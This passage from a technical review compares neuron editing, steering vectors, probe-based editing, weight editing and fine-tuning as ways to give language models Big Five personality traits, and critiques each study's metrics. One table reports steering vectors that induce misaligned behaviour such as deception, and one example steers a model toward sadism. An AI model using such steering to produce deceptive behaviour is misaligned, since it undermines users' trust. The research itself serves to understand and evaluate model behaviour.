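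A neuron has to pass two filters. Its $d$ must be above 0.8 or below −0.8, which psychologists conventionally call a large effect, and the size of its $s$ must be in the top 0.5%. The second filter excludes neurons that distinguish the descriptions reliably but only slightly. For example, a neuron with an $s$ of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.02 has a $d$ of 1.0, but shifting it by 0.02 would probably do very little.

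In practice, the size filter almost entirely determines which neurons are selected. At layer 12 of LLaMA-3-8B, the $d$ filter alone would let through 21% of the neurons for agreeableness and 40% for openness. In the two examples that Zheng and colleagues present as the noisiest, the $d$ filter removes only 1% to 4% of the neurons that pass the size filter.

While the model writes, the code changes each selected neuron's value $h$ to

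$$\tilde h = h+\gamma\cdot s$$

and leaves all the others alone. For the low end of the trait, it subtracts $\gamma\cdot s$. With $\gamma$ at 0.8, the neuron in the example gains 0.24 on every token. Unlike NPTI, DPN-LE makes its change after the multiplication by $\hat{h}W_3$, so each edited layer adds the same fixed vector to the residual stream every time. This makes DPN-LE a steering vector built from a small number of neurons.

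The "0.5% of neurons" that Zheng and colleagues report is a share of the neurons in layers 12 to 31, the layers they edit. The method selects about 72 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer. Across these layers, it selects an average of 711 neurons for the high end of a trait and 713 for the low end. An edit in either direction changes both groups, a total of 1,424 neurons, or about 0.3% of all feed-forward neurons in the model. NPTI's two groups average 21,223 and 22,140 neurons, together 9.5% of the model's feed-forward neurons.

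### What the smaller edit saves

Zheng and colleagues report a trait score of 9.11 for DPN-LE, against 9.43 for NPTI, and much smaller losses on GSM8K than NPTI. They measured the trait score at the best editing strength for each end of each trait, between 0.8 and 1.5, while they ran all the ability tests, including GSM8K, at 0.8. At that strength, DPN-LE's trait score averages only 8.02.

| | NPTI | DPN-LE, best strengths | DPN-LE, strength 0.8 |
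|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons selected (high end / low end) | 21,223 / 22,140 | 711 / 713 | 711 / 713 |
| Trait score | 9.43 | 9.11 | 8.02 |
| Fluency | 9.86 | 9.08 | 9.85 |
| GSM8K (high / low) | −16.0 / −40.8 | no average reported | −10.3 / −5.1 |
| TriviaQA, exact match (high / low) | −5.1 / −6.5 | no average reported | −6.2 / −8.2 |
| HotpotQA, exact match (high / low) | +0.5 / −1.5 | no average reported | −1.6 / −1.4 |

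A method with no effect scores about 6 on the trait scale, so 8.02 is only halfway from there to the maximum. The fairest comparison would be to weaken NPTI until it also scored about 8 and then measure its GSM8K loss, but Zheng and colleagues don't report that comparison.

Three of the ten edits can be compared at DPN-LE's best strength, because for high extraversion, high neuroticism and high openness that strength is 0.8, the same as in the ability test. Their GSM8K loss averages 13.5 points with DPN-LE and 19.9 with NPTI, so the smaller edit still does less damage, but the advantage is modest. The much larger improvement, from a loss of 40.8 points to 5.1, comes from low-end edits, all of which had a best strength above 0.8. For low agreeableness, the edited model scored 1.1 points above the unedited one at 0.8, but the best trait score required 1.5, so the model may not have been very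 disagreeable during the maths test.

On TriviaQA, DPN-LE loses slightly more performance than NPTI, even though it produces a weaker trait. This counts against the simple idea that damage depends on the number of neurons edited, because DPN-LE edits 97% fewer neurons and should have lost less here too.

A weighted version, DPN-LE$_w$, multiplies each neuron's change by a factor between 0.75 and 1, with larger factors for neurons with a larger $d$. Its average GSM8K losses are 7.1 points for the high end and 5.9 for the low end, and it does slightly better than NPTI on TriviaQA, with losses of 4.0 and 5.9. But the factors also weaken the whole edit. At a strength of 0.8 its trait score is 7.84, so its losses are probably smaller partly because it induces less of the trait.

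The experiments on the number of neurons give better support for a small selection. With the strength fixed at 1.0, Zheng and colleagues varied the share of neurons they selected in each layer:

| Share selected per layer | Trait score | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.55 | 9.90 |
| 0.5% | 8.59 | 9.33 |
| 1% | 8.60 | 8.46 |
| 3% | 8.68 | 7.78 |

Editing 3% of neurons instead of 0.5% changes six times as many but raises the trait score by only 0.09, while fluency drops sharply. Deng and colleagues saw something similar when they stopped reducing the weight of weakly related neurons. Strong edits can still reduce fluency even when they change few neurons. When Zheng and colleagues raised the strength to 1.5, average fluency fell to 5.42, and for extraversion it fell to 2.67, close to the lowest possible score of 2. The extraversion score also fell, presumably because the text was too incoherent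 to show much personality.

### The questionnaire and Qwen

Zheng and colleagues also tested how closely the edited model could match the answers that each of 300 real people gave to the 300-item IPIP-NEO. The score is the gap between the model's answers and the person's, summed over the five traits, so lower is better. NPTI scored 3.50, DPN-LE$_w$ 6.64 and DPN-LE 6.75. An unedited model given a few example answers in the prompt scored 5.96. Zheng and colleagues attribute DPN-LE's weak result to editing so few neurons, but NPTI also had the advantage of using each person's results on the 120-item version as a guide, which DPN-LE didn't do.

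On Qwen2.5-7B, DPN-LE averaged 8.89 on PersonalityBench with the same strength for every trait, against 8.44 for a one-adjective prompt and 8.19 for a detailed description. Choosing the better prompt for each trait would give 8.80, practically the same as DPN-LE. Zheng and colleagues describe DPN-LE's score as the best in the comparison, but the comparison leaves out NPTI, which averages 9.47 on the same model in Deng and colleagues' results. Zheng and colleagues report no fluency or ability scores for the edited Qwen model, so the claim that DPN-LE preserves ability depends on the LLaMA-3-8B results alone.

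### How specific the neurons are

Fewer than 1,500 neurons are enough to give LLaMA-3-8B a recognisable trait, and most of the neurons that NPTI edits are probably unnecessary for that. The remaining neurons aren't necessarily specific to personality, because DPN-LE selects them by comparing one character with the opposite character, without checking what they do during a maths problem. Zheng and colleagues call the neurons for the two ends mutually exclusive, but this follows from the selection rule, since no neuron can have a $d$ above 0.8 and below −0.8 at once. Even a neuron with a $d$ of 0.85 is hardly exclusive to one end. If its values follow a bell curve, a random low-trait prompt will produce a higher value than a random high-trait prompt about 27% of the time.

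The remaining losses also suggest that these neurons have other functions. DPN-LE's edit for high neuroticism lowers the GSM8K score by 18.8 points, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that the edited neurons overlap with those used for reasoning. They propose that future methods exclude neurons that are active in reasoning tasks.

Haider and colleagues instead keep the shared neurons but edit them only some of the time. They found that a neuron often takes different ranges of values for different concepts, so they changed it only while its value was in the range for the concept they wanted to remove. The harm to other concepts was up to 25 percentage points smaller than from switching the neuron off, and up to 14 points smaller on a Llama model. They removed concepts such as news topics and emotions, so whether this would work for adding a personality trait is an open question. NPTI and DPN-LE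 both make their additions regardless of the neuron's current value.

The team that designed DPN-LE ran the comparison between it and NPTI, and measured about fifteen times as much damage from NPTI as NPTI's own designers did. Both teams had a reason to prefer the result they got. Neither team tried editing the same number of randomly chosen neurons by a similar amount, so their results don't show how much of the damage comes from changing these particular neurons and how much from changing the model at all.

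## Steering along trait directions and editing stored associations

DPN-LE in effect adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. A steering vector does the same but isn't limited to what a few selected neurons can contribute. Like the neuron edits, it changes only activations. Other methods work on what the model has stored. One of them, PALETTE, rewrites weights, so its effect carries over into later conversations.

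### How researchers compute a trait direction

Most teams run contrasting texts through the model, average the activations for each kind of text and subtract one average from the other. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, did this for 14 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each trait, they had a Llama model write short first-person statements as someone with the trait and as someone without it, and kept 500 of each. They presented every statement to the target model as its own answer to "Tell me about yourself" and recorded the residual stream at each layer $\ell$. If $\mu_\ell^{\uparrow}$ and $\mu_\ell^{\downarrow}$ are the two averages, the steering vector and the edit are

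$$v_\ell=\frac{\mu_\ell^{\uparrow}-\mu_\ell^{\downarrow}}{2},\qquad h_\ell\leftarrow h_\ell+\alpha v_\ell$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Dividing by two gives $\alpha$ a meaning that carries over between layers. At $\alpha=1$, the edit moves an activation from the midpoint between the two averages to the high-trait average. Without such a unit, a strength that is far too weak in one layer may be ruinous in another, because activations differ so much in size. For openness in Gemma-3-12B, the best strength was 8, so the push goes far beyond the activations that ordinary open-minded statements produce.

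Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, also subtract averages, but they use the high-trait and low-trait replies in BIG5-CHAT and read the activations at the last token. They combine the directions from all layers into one per trait, giving more weight to layers that separate high-trait from low-trait replies well.

Both methods treat a trait as something a text either has or lacks. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, looked for directions that follow its degree. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, including Tony Soprano and Hermione Granger, with a rating and a short explanation for every item. The ratings gave each character a score for each trait, and the explanations served as character descriptions. They put the descriptions in the prompt, asked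 the model ten general questions, recorded its activations and fitted

$$s=w^{\top}a+b+\varepsilon$$

Here $s$ is a trait score, $a$ is the average activation for all characters with that score, $b$ is a constant, $\varepsilon$ is the error, and $w$ is the trait direction. Ten items per trait allow at most 41 different scores, while $w$ has thousands of entries, so a close fit would prove little. A better test used adjectives that played no part in the fitting. For every trait, the direction separated adjectives for the high end from those for the low end, most clearly in the middle to late layers.

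Frising and Balcells's five directions are nearly perpendicular, which suggests that an experimenter could change one trait without changing the others. Bhandari and colleagues' directions overlap much more. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, is 0.68 between extraversion and openness and −0.55 between agreeableness and neuroticism. When they forced all five directions to be perpendicular, steering became much weaker. Blas and colleagues also found that steering one trait shifts the others. A model steered toward extraversion will therefore probably sound more open as well.

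### Choosing the layer and the strength

Blas and colleagues tried every layer and found that steering generally worked best near the middle of the model, as Deng and colleagues found for neuron edits. Adding the vector at every generated token worked better than at every second one. Up to the best strength, the trait score rose roughly in proportion to $\alpha$. A straight line explained at least 75% of the variation in 96% of the cases, and at least 95% in about half of them. An experimenter who wants a moderately anxious model can therefore get reasonably close with half the best strength.

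Bhandari and colleagues argue that no fixed layer suits every trait and prompt, so they steer at two layers, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. To find the first, they apply a tiny push at each layer while the model reads neutral prompts, and pick the layer where the push changes the next-token probabilities most. They choose the second separately for each prompt, as the layer where the push changes the model's output scores most.

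They tested this on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct with interview-style questions based on the BFI. A GPT judge rated the model 2.64 points higher on a 1-to-5 scale when they steered it toward the high end of a trait than toward the low end. The difference was 1.47 with only the fixed layer and 0.98 with only the prompt-specific layer. The gain from the prompt-specific layer is surprisingly large, since that layer receives a fifth of the push. They suggest that a small change early in a reply affects everything the model writes after it. But the selection rule finds layers where a push has a large effect of any kind, not necessarily on personality.

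Adding 6 to the difference between the two ends converts it to the ten-point scale used for NPTI, so the interview result becomes 8.64. On situational questions like those in Deng and colleagues' test, the difference was only about 2.1, which converts to 8.1. On the same model, NPTI scored 9.43 and Activation Addition 8.20. The comparison is rough because Bhandari and colleagues asked the model only to answer naturally and briefly, while Deng and colleagues asked it to imagine being a real person.

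The edits seem to reduce ability only slightly. Across the ten edits, the change in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy ranged from −2.2 to +0.5 percentage points on MMLU and from −6 to +2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Like the MMLU results for other methods, these scores are weak evidence of how the edits affect long calculations.

### Directions, prompts and neurons compared

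Blas and colleagues compared their vectors with Personality Prompting (P²), a common baseline for Big Five steering. The vectors did better in 11 of the 14 models, by 3.6% to 16.4%, and the exceptions were all Gemma models. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, the prompt scored 9.0 and the vector 7.5, and in the smallest Gemma the vectors almost never worked. Combining prompt and vector beat either alone in 13 of the 14 models, so it is probably best to use both when possible.

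The comparison favored the vectors. Blas and colleagues appear to have picked the best layer and strength for each trait on the same questions they used for the final scores, and they describe no such tuning for the prompt. The replies also began with "I would" and were at most 64 tokens long, which left little room for strong steering to degrade the text.

They did not test neuron edits, but three of their models also appear in Wei and colleagues' tests of NPTI. Both teams used a ten-point scale and a detailed personality prompt as a baseline:

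| Model | Prompt, Wei | NPTI, Wei | Prompt, Blas | Vector, Blas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.37 | 9.55 | 8.3 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.35 | 9.83 | 8.5 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 9.27 | 9.81 | 8.6 | 9.1 |

The vector gains more over its prompt than NPTI does over its own on Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B, and NPTI gains slightly more on Qwen3-14B. But Wei and colleagues' prompts had already scored above 9.2, which left NPTI less room to improve, so these figures don't favour either method. In Deng and colleagues' direct comparison, neuron editing clearly outperformed their vector method, Activation Addition, but they didn't search for settings as thoroughly as Blas and colleagues did.

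A direction seems the better choice for adjusting the strength of a trait smoothly or changing it partway through a reply. Blas and colleagues switched vectors while a Llama model wrote an essay on *Finding Nemo*. Under a vector for sadism, Nemo's father became a villain who relishes his son's suffering, and the film's gentler tone returned when they switched to another vector. There is better evidence for selecting neurons when the aim is the strongest possible trait. Nobody has reported results on a maths test like GSM8K for these vectors, so the damage they do can't be compared with the large losses that Zheng and colleagues measured for NPTI.

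### What happens at high strength

Steering too strongly makes the text less coherent and eventually weakens the trait. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested vectors for 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, adding each at layer 15 with strengths from 1 to 20. The trait score rose at first, peaked at a low to moderate strength and then fell. Coherence and relevance to the question fell from the start and approached zero at the highest strengths.

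They compared steering with a prompt that simply tells the model who it is. GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 0 to 100:

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Big Five traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Their explanation is that a vector can change how a model expresses itself but cannot supply the facts needed to play Marie Curie. That fits the table and would make personality traits among the best uses for steering. However, they write that personality traits peaked lower than stock characters in their experiments with steering strength. This is the opposite of what the table shows, and they do not explain the discrepancy. They list fine-tuning as a third method but report no results for it.

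Across all behaviours, coherence averaged 49 with steering and about 88 with prompting, while relevance averaged 44 and about 80, so steered models often acted out the behaviour instead of answering the question. The averages for personality traits alone may be better.

Larger sets of contrasting examples made stronger steering possible. In the plotted case, a vegan persona, a vector built from a small dataset worked best at a low strength, while one built from a larger dataset kept improving as the strength increased. The distance between the two sets of examples had practically no correlation (−0.05) with how well the vector steered, although it seems an obvious sign of a good vector.

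Other teams found the same limit. Frising and Balcells got gibberish at strengths above 0.4, though this threshold can't be compared with Bas and Novak's because the vectors differ in length. Bhandari and colleagues raised the strength only while average fluency stayed at about 3.5 out of 5, but some of the text still broke down. When they steered LLaMA toward low conscientiousness and asked about writing an essay, the model proposed to "wing it", then to play video games, and ended with "I don I don wanna do this anymore!"

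Their fluency scores also need some caution, because the judge's fluency instructions, as printed in their appendix, are for rating how strongly the reply shows the trait. This may be a copying mistake, since LLaMA steered toward low neuroticism scored 1.0 for the trait and 5.0 for fluency, and the two scores should be similar if both measured neuroticism.

Part of the problem may be that a constant vector pushes equally hard at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured what a prompt does to the activations by running the same reply through the model with and without the steering instruction. The prompt changed some tokens' activations strongly and others hardly at all. A constant vector, by contrast, pushes just as hard on a comma as on the word that carries the attitude. They therefore trained a small function that reads each token's activation $A$ and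 sets the strength for that token:

$$\lambda(A)=\max(0,\;A\cdot w+b)$$

The edit adds $\alpha\,\lambda(A)$ times the steering vector, so it has no effect when $\lambda(A)$ is zero. Heyman and Vandeputte report that the method outperforms earlier steering methods, especially when they compare only highly coherent replies, and that it compares favourably with prompting for personas.

### When the prompt asks for something else

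Developers often combine a steering vector with a system prompt, the standing instructions they give a chatbot, and the prompt may describe a different character. Frising and Balcells tested this by giving a model five introverted and five extraverted statements and having it choose the five that fitted it best. The best vector moved the choices all the way from introverted to extraverted statements when the prompt described no character. When the prompt described an extraverted person, the vector had no visible effect at any strength, and the model chose extraverted statements even when the vector pushed hard toward introversion.

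They conclude that explicit personality cues in a prompt override steering vectors, but they tested only extraversion, and half the statements came from the questionnaire they had used to build the direction. Their edit was also weak. On open-ended questions, they judged from reading the replies that steering changed little even without a character in the prompt. They added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, whereas Blas and colleagues added theirs at every token of the reply and found that adding it less often weakened the effect.

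Stronger edits can sometimes overcome a contrary prompt. The method in *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models* starts with a probe at each layer, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether the prompt asked for a neurotic, extraverted or agreeable answer. The researchers measured how much information the activations gave the probe. For three equally common personalities, the maximum is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.099. In LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct, the information averaged 0.42 in the first four layers and 0.88 in the next four, and reached the maximum by the middle of the model. Because the prompt named the personality, the probe may partly detect the instruction itself, so this result doesn't show that the model stores a personality there.

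The method then uses each probe as a boundary. For the target personality, the probe computes a score $w\cdot R+b$ from the activation $R$. Whenever the probe does not yet recognise the target, the code adds

$$\Delta=\frac{\sigma^{-1}(\hat p)-b-w\cdot R}{\lVert w\rVert}\cdot\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

where $\hat p$ is the probability the probe should assign to the target and $\sigma^{-1}(\hat p)=\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$ is the score that corresponds to it. This is the shortest shift that produces that score. To take invented numbers, if the current score is −1, the length of $w$ is 2 and $\hat p$ is 0.9, the score has to rise by about 3.2 and the shift has a length of 1.6. The code repeats this at every layer for every new token, so the size of the push varies with need. It changes only activations, and it makes replies take about three times as long.

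In the tests, the prompt asked for one of the three personalities and the edit was meant to produce another. On the base version of LLaMA 3.1 8B, a classifier recognised the target personality in 44% of the replies on average, compared with 33% and 30% for two earlier fact-editing methods. Results varied widely between pairs. The edit turned an agreeable prompt into a neurotic reply 49% of the time, but a neurotic prompt into an agreeable reply only 3% of the time. On the two chat models, the change from neurotic to agreeable also worked in only 2% to 3% of cases. The researchers point out that neuroticism and agreeableness lie far apart in the middle layers, with extraversion between them. That distance explains why the pair is hard, but not why changing neurotic to agreeable is so much harder than the reverse.

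So a contrary prompt does not always override an activation edit, but it overrides even this far more forceful edit more than half the time.

### Rewriting what the model stores about itself

*Personality Editing for Language Models through Relevant Knowledge Editing* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adapts a technique for changing single facts in a model's weights, for example so that the model names Marseille as the capital of France. The adapted method, PALETTE, treats a preference as a fact about the word "I". It uses the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator instead of the Big Five. The Myers-Briggs questionnaire sorts people by four either-or preferences, such as thinking or feeling.

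One question asks whether emotional appeals or factual arguments are more persuasive. If the model answers that it feels more persuaded by emotional appeals, the edit makes "factual" the continuation of "I usually feel more persuaded by". It does so by changing a weight matrix $W_0$ in a feed-forward layer:

$$W=W_0+(v-W_0k)\,\frac{k^{\top}C^{-1}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

The vector $k$ is the layer's input for this prompt, and $v$ is the output that leads to the new answer. After the edit, multiplying $W$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$. The matrix $C$ describes the layer's usual inputs and helps limit how much the edit changes the output for inputs unlike $k$. Hwang and colleagues applied twelve such edits, which took about 27 seconds for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Because the edits change what the model associates with "I", the researchers hoped the preference would also show in ordinary conversation.

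To some extent it did. The models replied to remarks from a set of emotional dialogues, and GPT-4o judged which preference each reply expressed. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the edit raised the share of replies expressing thinking from 37% to 62%, while a prompt asking for the same preference lowered it to 31%. The edit did better than the prompt on five of the eight preferences. But in Mistral-7B, the edit raised thinking only from 38% to 44%, while the prompt raised it to 59%. The prompt did better on all eight preferences in that model. As with NPTI, editing seems to outperform prompting mainly in small models that follow personality prompts poorly.

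The edit made the model slightly less capable. On a programming test, the unedited Qwen model solved 14% of the problems, and the edited versions solved between 10% and 14%.

PALETTE's edit stays in the weights, but a contrary prompt can still weaken the trait. Hwang and colleagues prompted the edited and unedited Qwen models to express the preference opposite to the edited one, then had GPT-4o choose the reply that did so better. It chose the edited model's reply only 6% to 39% of the time, so the edit reduced the prompt's effect. But the comparison is relative, so the edited model may still have expressed the opposite preference, only less strongly than the unedited model.

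The edited model also has a higher robustness score on three of the four pairs. However, the score rises as the rate of a preference approaches 50%, so a model that kept its edited preference in nine replies out of ten would score badly.

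## Fine-tuning on text that expresses a trait

PALETTE changes a model's weights by rewriting a dozen stored associations. Fine-tuning changes them by training on thousands of example replies, so researchers don't have to decide beforehand where in the model the trait is located. The result depends heavily on the examples. When Li and colleagues built BIG5-CHAT, the main dataset for this kind of training, they started from text by people with measured personality scores so that the traits would not just reflect how another model portrays them.

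### From Facebook posts to 100,000 replies

Li and colleagues started with 846,304 Facebook posts, each with its author's Big Five scores. For each trait, they split the posts into thirds by score and labelled the top third "high" and the bottom third "low". They then fine-tuned five copies of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, which they called experts, one per trait. Each prompt gave the trait, the level and the first five words of a post, and the expert learned to write the rest. For example, one post begins "who's got time to eat?" and continues "I'll just have a can of frosting."

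Experts trained this way write like people on Facebook, which makes them poor at conversation. Their sample outputs include "rusted root at the lilac festival" and "do not pass go, do not collect $200." Li and colleagues therefore had a larger model, LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, write the replies, and used the experts only to influence it as it wrote.

The method adds the expert's logits, the scores it gives to possible next tokens, to the larger model's:

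$$z=z_{\text{base}}+\gamma\,z_{\text{expert}}$$

Li and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5 and always took the token with the highest total. Suppose the reply so far is "Tonight I'd like a" and the vocabulary has only two words. With invented numbers and an expert prompted for high extraversion, the sum works out like this:

| Next word | Base logit | Expert logit | Sum | Probability, base alone | Probability, combined |
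|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rest | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 73% | 38% |
| party | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 27% | 62% |

The base model alone would write "rest", but the combination writes "party". With $\gamma$ below one third, the combination would also write "rest". Adding logits has the same effect as multiplying probabilities, so a word needs reasonable support from both models. This keeps the replies coherent, because the 70B model gives a very low score to a sudden line about a lilac festival, and adding half the expert's logit usually can't make up for it.

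The sum also brings in features of Facebook posts that are unrelated to the trait. Li and colleagues describe the method as adding the difference between the two models' logits, but their formula contains no subtraction. Nothing therefore removes the general style of the posts, which were written by people with a median age of 22. Replies expressing high and low levels of the trait should share that style, which limits how much it distorts comparisons between them.

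Li and colleagues built BIG5-CHAT from 10,000 scenarios sampled from SODA, a collection of everyday dialogues written by GPT-3.5. For each scenario, they generated one reply high and one reply low in each of the five traits, which makes 100,000 replies. Each item pairs a single remark from SODA with a single reply, so the dataset has no examples of someone keeping up a trait over several turns.

### Does the data express the traits?

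To check the experts, Li and colleagues trained a classifier to predict an author's traits from a Facebook post, and it was 93.8% accurate on posts it had not seen. The experts then completed 1,000 posts from their first five words, and the classifier identified the intended trait level in 80.4% of them. When GPT-4o-mini was given the same five words, an example post and the trait, the figure was 59.2%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

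That comparison probably makes the expert look better than it is. The first five words of a real post may point toward the opposite personality, and the experts had been trained on this exact task. When GPT-4o-mini could instead write a whole post on a given topic, it reached 78.5%. The classifier was also trained on the same collection of posts as the experts, so it favours text with whatever features mark a trait on Facebook. Neither this classifier nor retrained versions did much better than guessing on student essays with personality labels.

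The check also covers only the experts' posts, not the 100,000 replies. The best evidence about the replies comes from two graduate students, who compared 200 of them with replies from the same 70B model prompted to have the trait. They judged that the BIG5-CHAT reply expressed the trait better in 50% of cases and worse in 10%, with the rest tied. The figures for realism were almost the same.

### Training on the pairs

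In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example starts with an instruction such as "You are a person with the following Big Five personality trait: openness - high." The other speaker's remark follows, and the model learns to produce the high-openness reply. The low-openness reply to the same remark appears in a separate example with the instruction for low openness, and SFT doesn't directly compare the two replies.

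DPO does compare them. For a remark with preferred reply $y^{+}$ and rejected reply $y^{-}$, the trainer minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^{+})}{\pi_0(y^{+})}-\log\frac{\pi(y^{-})}{\pi_0(y^{-})}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the probability under the original model, $\sigma$ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the agreeable reply and halves that of the hostile one, the bracket becomes log 4, or 1.39, and the loss falls to about 0.63. It falls by exactly the same amount if the agreeable reply gets no more likely and the hostile one becomes four times less likely. DPO can therefore succeed largely by suppressing text, and that may be one reason it turns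 out to do more damage than SFT.

Both methods used LoRA in all layers and went through the data once. A run took about 24 hours on four graphics processors.

### What the questionnaires show

The table shows LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct's average scores across the five traits when the aim was a high score and when it was a low score. Perfect results would be 5.0 and 1.0, respectively.

| Method | BFI, high / low | IPIP-NEO, high / low |
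|---|---|---|
| No personality instruction | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| One-sentence prompt | 5.0 / 1.6 | 4.9 / 1.4 |
| Prompt listing adjectives | 5.0 / 1.0 | 4.9 / 1.2 |
| Ten example replies in the prompt | 4.1 / 2.2 | 3.7 / 2.3 |
| SFT | 5.0 / 1.3 | 4.9 / 1.2 |
| DPO | 5.0 / 1.4 | 4.9 / 1.2 |
| SFT, with ten example replies in the prompt | 4.2 / 2.1 | 3.9 / 2.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that training induces stronger traits than prompting. A sentence like "You are a person with high openness" already brings the model to the top of the scale, so the comparison can't show a difference at the high end. At the low end, SFT improves on this kind of prompt by 0.3 points on the BFI and 0.2 on the IPIP-NEO. A prompt that lists adjectives does at least as well as SFT on both tests. Li and colleagues leave it out of their main comparison because many of its words, such as "talkative" and "anxious", also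 appear in the questionnaires. This is a fair reason to distrust that prompt's score of 1.0, but it means that the claim for training depends on a comparison with a very simple prompt.

In the 8B model, SFT has no clear advantage even over that prompt. It scores 4.8 and 2.0 on the BFI, compared with 4.7 and 2.0 for the prompt.

Li and colleagues also had the models reply to new SODA remarks and ran their classifier on the replies. DPO expressed the traits significantly better than prompting did, while SFT did about as well as prompting. The gain from SFT therefore appears in questionnaire answers but hardly at all in the model's writing, as measured by this classifier.

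SFT does come closer than prompting or DPO to the way traits correlate in people. People who score high on one trait tend to score high or low on certain others, and Li and colleagues calculated these correlations from about 619,000 people's answers to the IPIP-NEO. They then measured how far each method's table of correlations was from the human one, with 0 meaning identical. The distance was 2.10 for prompting, 2.06 for DPO and 1.55 for SFT. Across the ten pairs of traits, this is a typical gap of about 0.47 per pair for prompting and 0.35 for SFT. Correlations run only from −1 to 1, so even SFT is still some way from the human pattern. It matches neuroticism least well.

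### The trained models still received the instruction

The test instructions named the trait and its level, as in training, so the SFT score of 1.3 reflects both the training and an instruction to be, for example, low in openness. The untrained model scored 1.6 with the instruction alone, so training lowered the score by a further 0.3. The full drop from 3.8 to 1.3 therefore can't all be attributed to a trait stored in the weights.

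The last row of the table comes closest to a test under other conditions. In it, the fine-tuned model read ten example replies by someone with the trait, under a heading that did not name the trait. Its BFI scores were 4.2 and 2.1, almost the same as the untrained model's 4.1 and 2.2 with such examples. Li and colleagues don't make clear whether the prompt also included the usual instruction. The trained trait either nearly vanished without that instruction or, if the instruction was there, was weakened by ten replies that expressed the same trait. Either case suggests that the trait is not very durable, although long prompts also make it harder for a model to answer a questionnaire properly.

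A model that responds more strongly to a label can be useful, for example to someone who wants to switch between ten personalities with one set of weights. But the stronger response is no reason to expect the trait to persist without the label, let alone when a user asks for the opposite. Developers who want a character that persists without a label train it in other ways, such as from written principles.

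### Effects on reasoning

Li and colleagues gave the 70B model tests of social reasoning, maths, truthfulness, common sense and general knowledge. Without any personality instruction it averaged 54.5. These are the averages for each trait, with the high end first:

| Trait | Prompt | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 54.0 / 53.7 | 60.5 / 58.9 | 54.3 / 56.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 47.9 / 41.9 | 60.9 / 56.9 | 53.1 / 42.2 |
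| Extraversion | 50.9 / 49.7 | 60.0 / 61.1 | 47.5 / 60.2 |
| Agreeableness | 53.6 / 50.5 | 60.4 / 57.2 | 49.7 / 51.3 |
| Neuroticism | 42.0 / 54.7 | 58.7 / 61.2 | 36.9 / 57.5 |
| Average | 49.7 / 50.1 | 60.1 / 59.1 | 48.3 / 53.4 |

SFT on BIG5-CHAT left the 70B model's reasoning about where it was, which is a good result compared with neuron edits. The model's average score rose whichever personality it was trained toward, but nearly all of the gain came from CommonsenseQA. The original 70B model scored 27.0% on that test, where guessing would give 20% and the much smaller 8B model scored 51.8%. The 70B model probably failed to answer in the expected form rather than lacking common sense, and SFT happened to fix that, raising the score to about 76%. Without CommonsenseQA, the average over the remaining eight results is 56.2 for the original model, 56.6 after SFT toward the high ends of the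 traits and 55.8 after SFT toward the low ends.

The 8B model fared worse. SFT lowered its average from 43.9 to 35.7 for the high ends of the traits and 32.3 for the low ends. Its score on the GSM8K maths problems fell from 64.7% to 14.5% and 12.1%, respectively.

In the 70B model, DPO for high neuroticism caused the largest single loss, cutting the maths average from 59.8 to 22.1. On GSM8K alone, the score fell from 80.6% to 15.2%. DPO for low neuroticism raised the GSM8K score to 91.0%, so the training method by itself does not ruin arithmetic. A one-sentence prompt for high neuroticism lowered the maths average to 29.1 without any training.

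The prompted, SFT and DPO models all scored 5.0 for neuroticism on the BFI, but their maths averages were 29.1, 59.4 and 22.1 respectively. The SFT model did as well as the original, so the trait as the questionnaire measures it isn't what lowers the other two models' maths scores. Perhaps the prompted and DPO models keep writing anxious text when they should be calculating, while the SFT model stops when it is given a maths problem. Reading the wrong answers would settle this, but Li and colleagues report only scores.

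### Is this how personality affects people?

Psychologists associate conscientiousness, agreeableness and openness with better reasoning in people, and neuroticism and extraversion with worse reasoning. Li and colleagues find a similar pattern in the 70B model for every trait except openness, and take this as a sign that their training instils deeper traits than prompting does.

The pattern holds for SFT, although the differences are only 1 to 4 points. It fails for agreeableness under DPO, where agreeable models do slightly worse than disagreeable ones, and for extraversion under prompting, where extraverted models do slightly better than introverted ones. Conscientiousness and neuroticism follow the pattern under all three methods. Since prompting alone produces the same result for these two traits, that result can't be evidence that training has a deeper effect than prompting.

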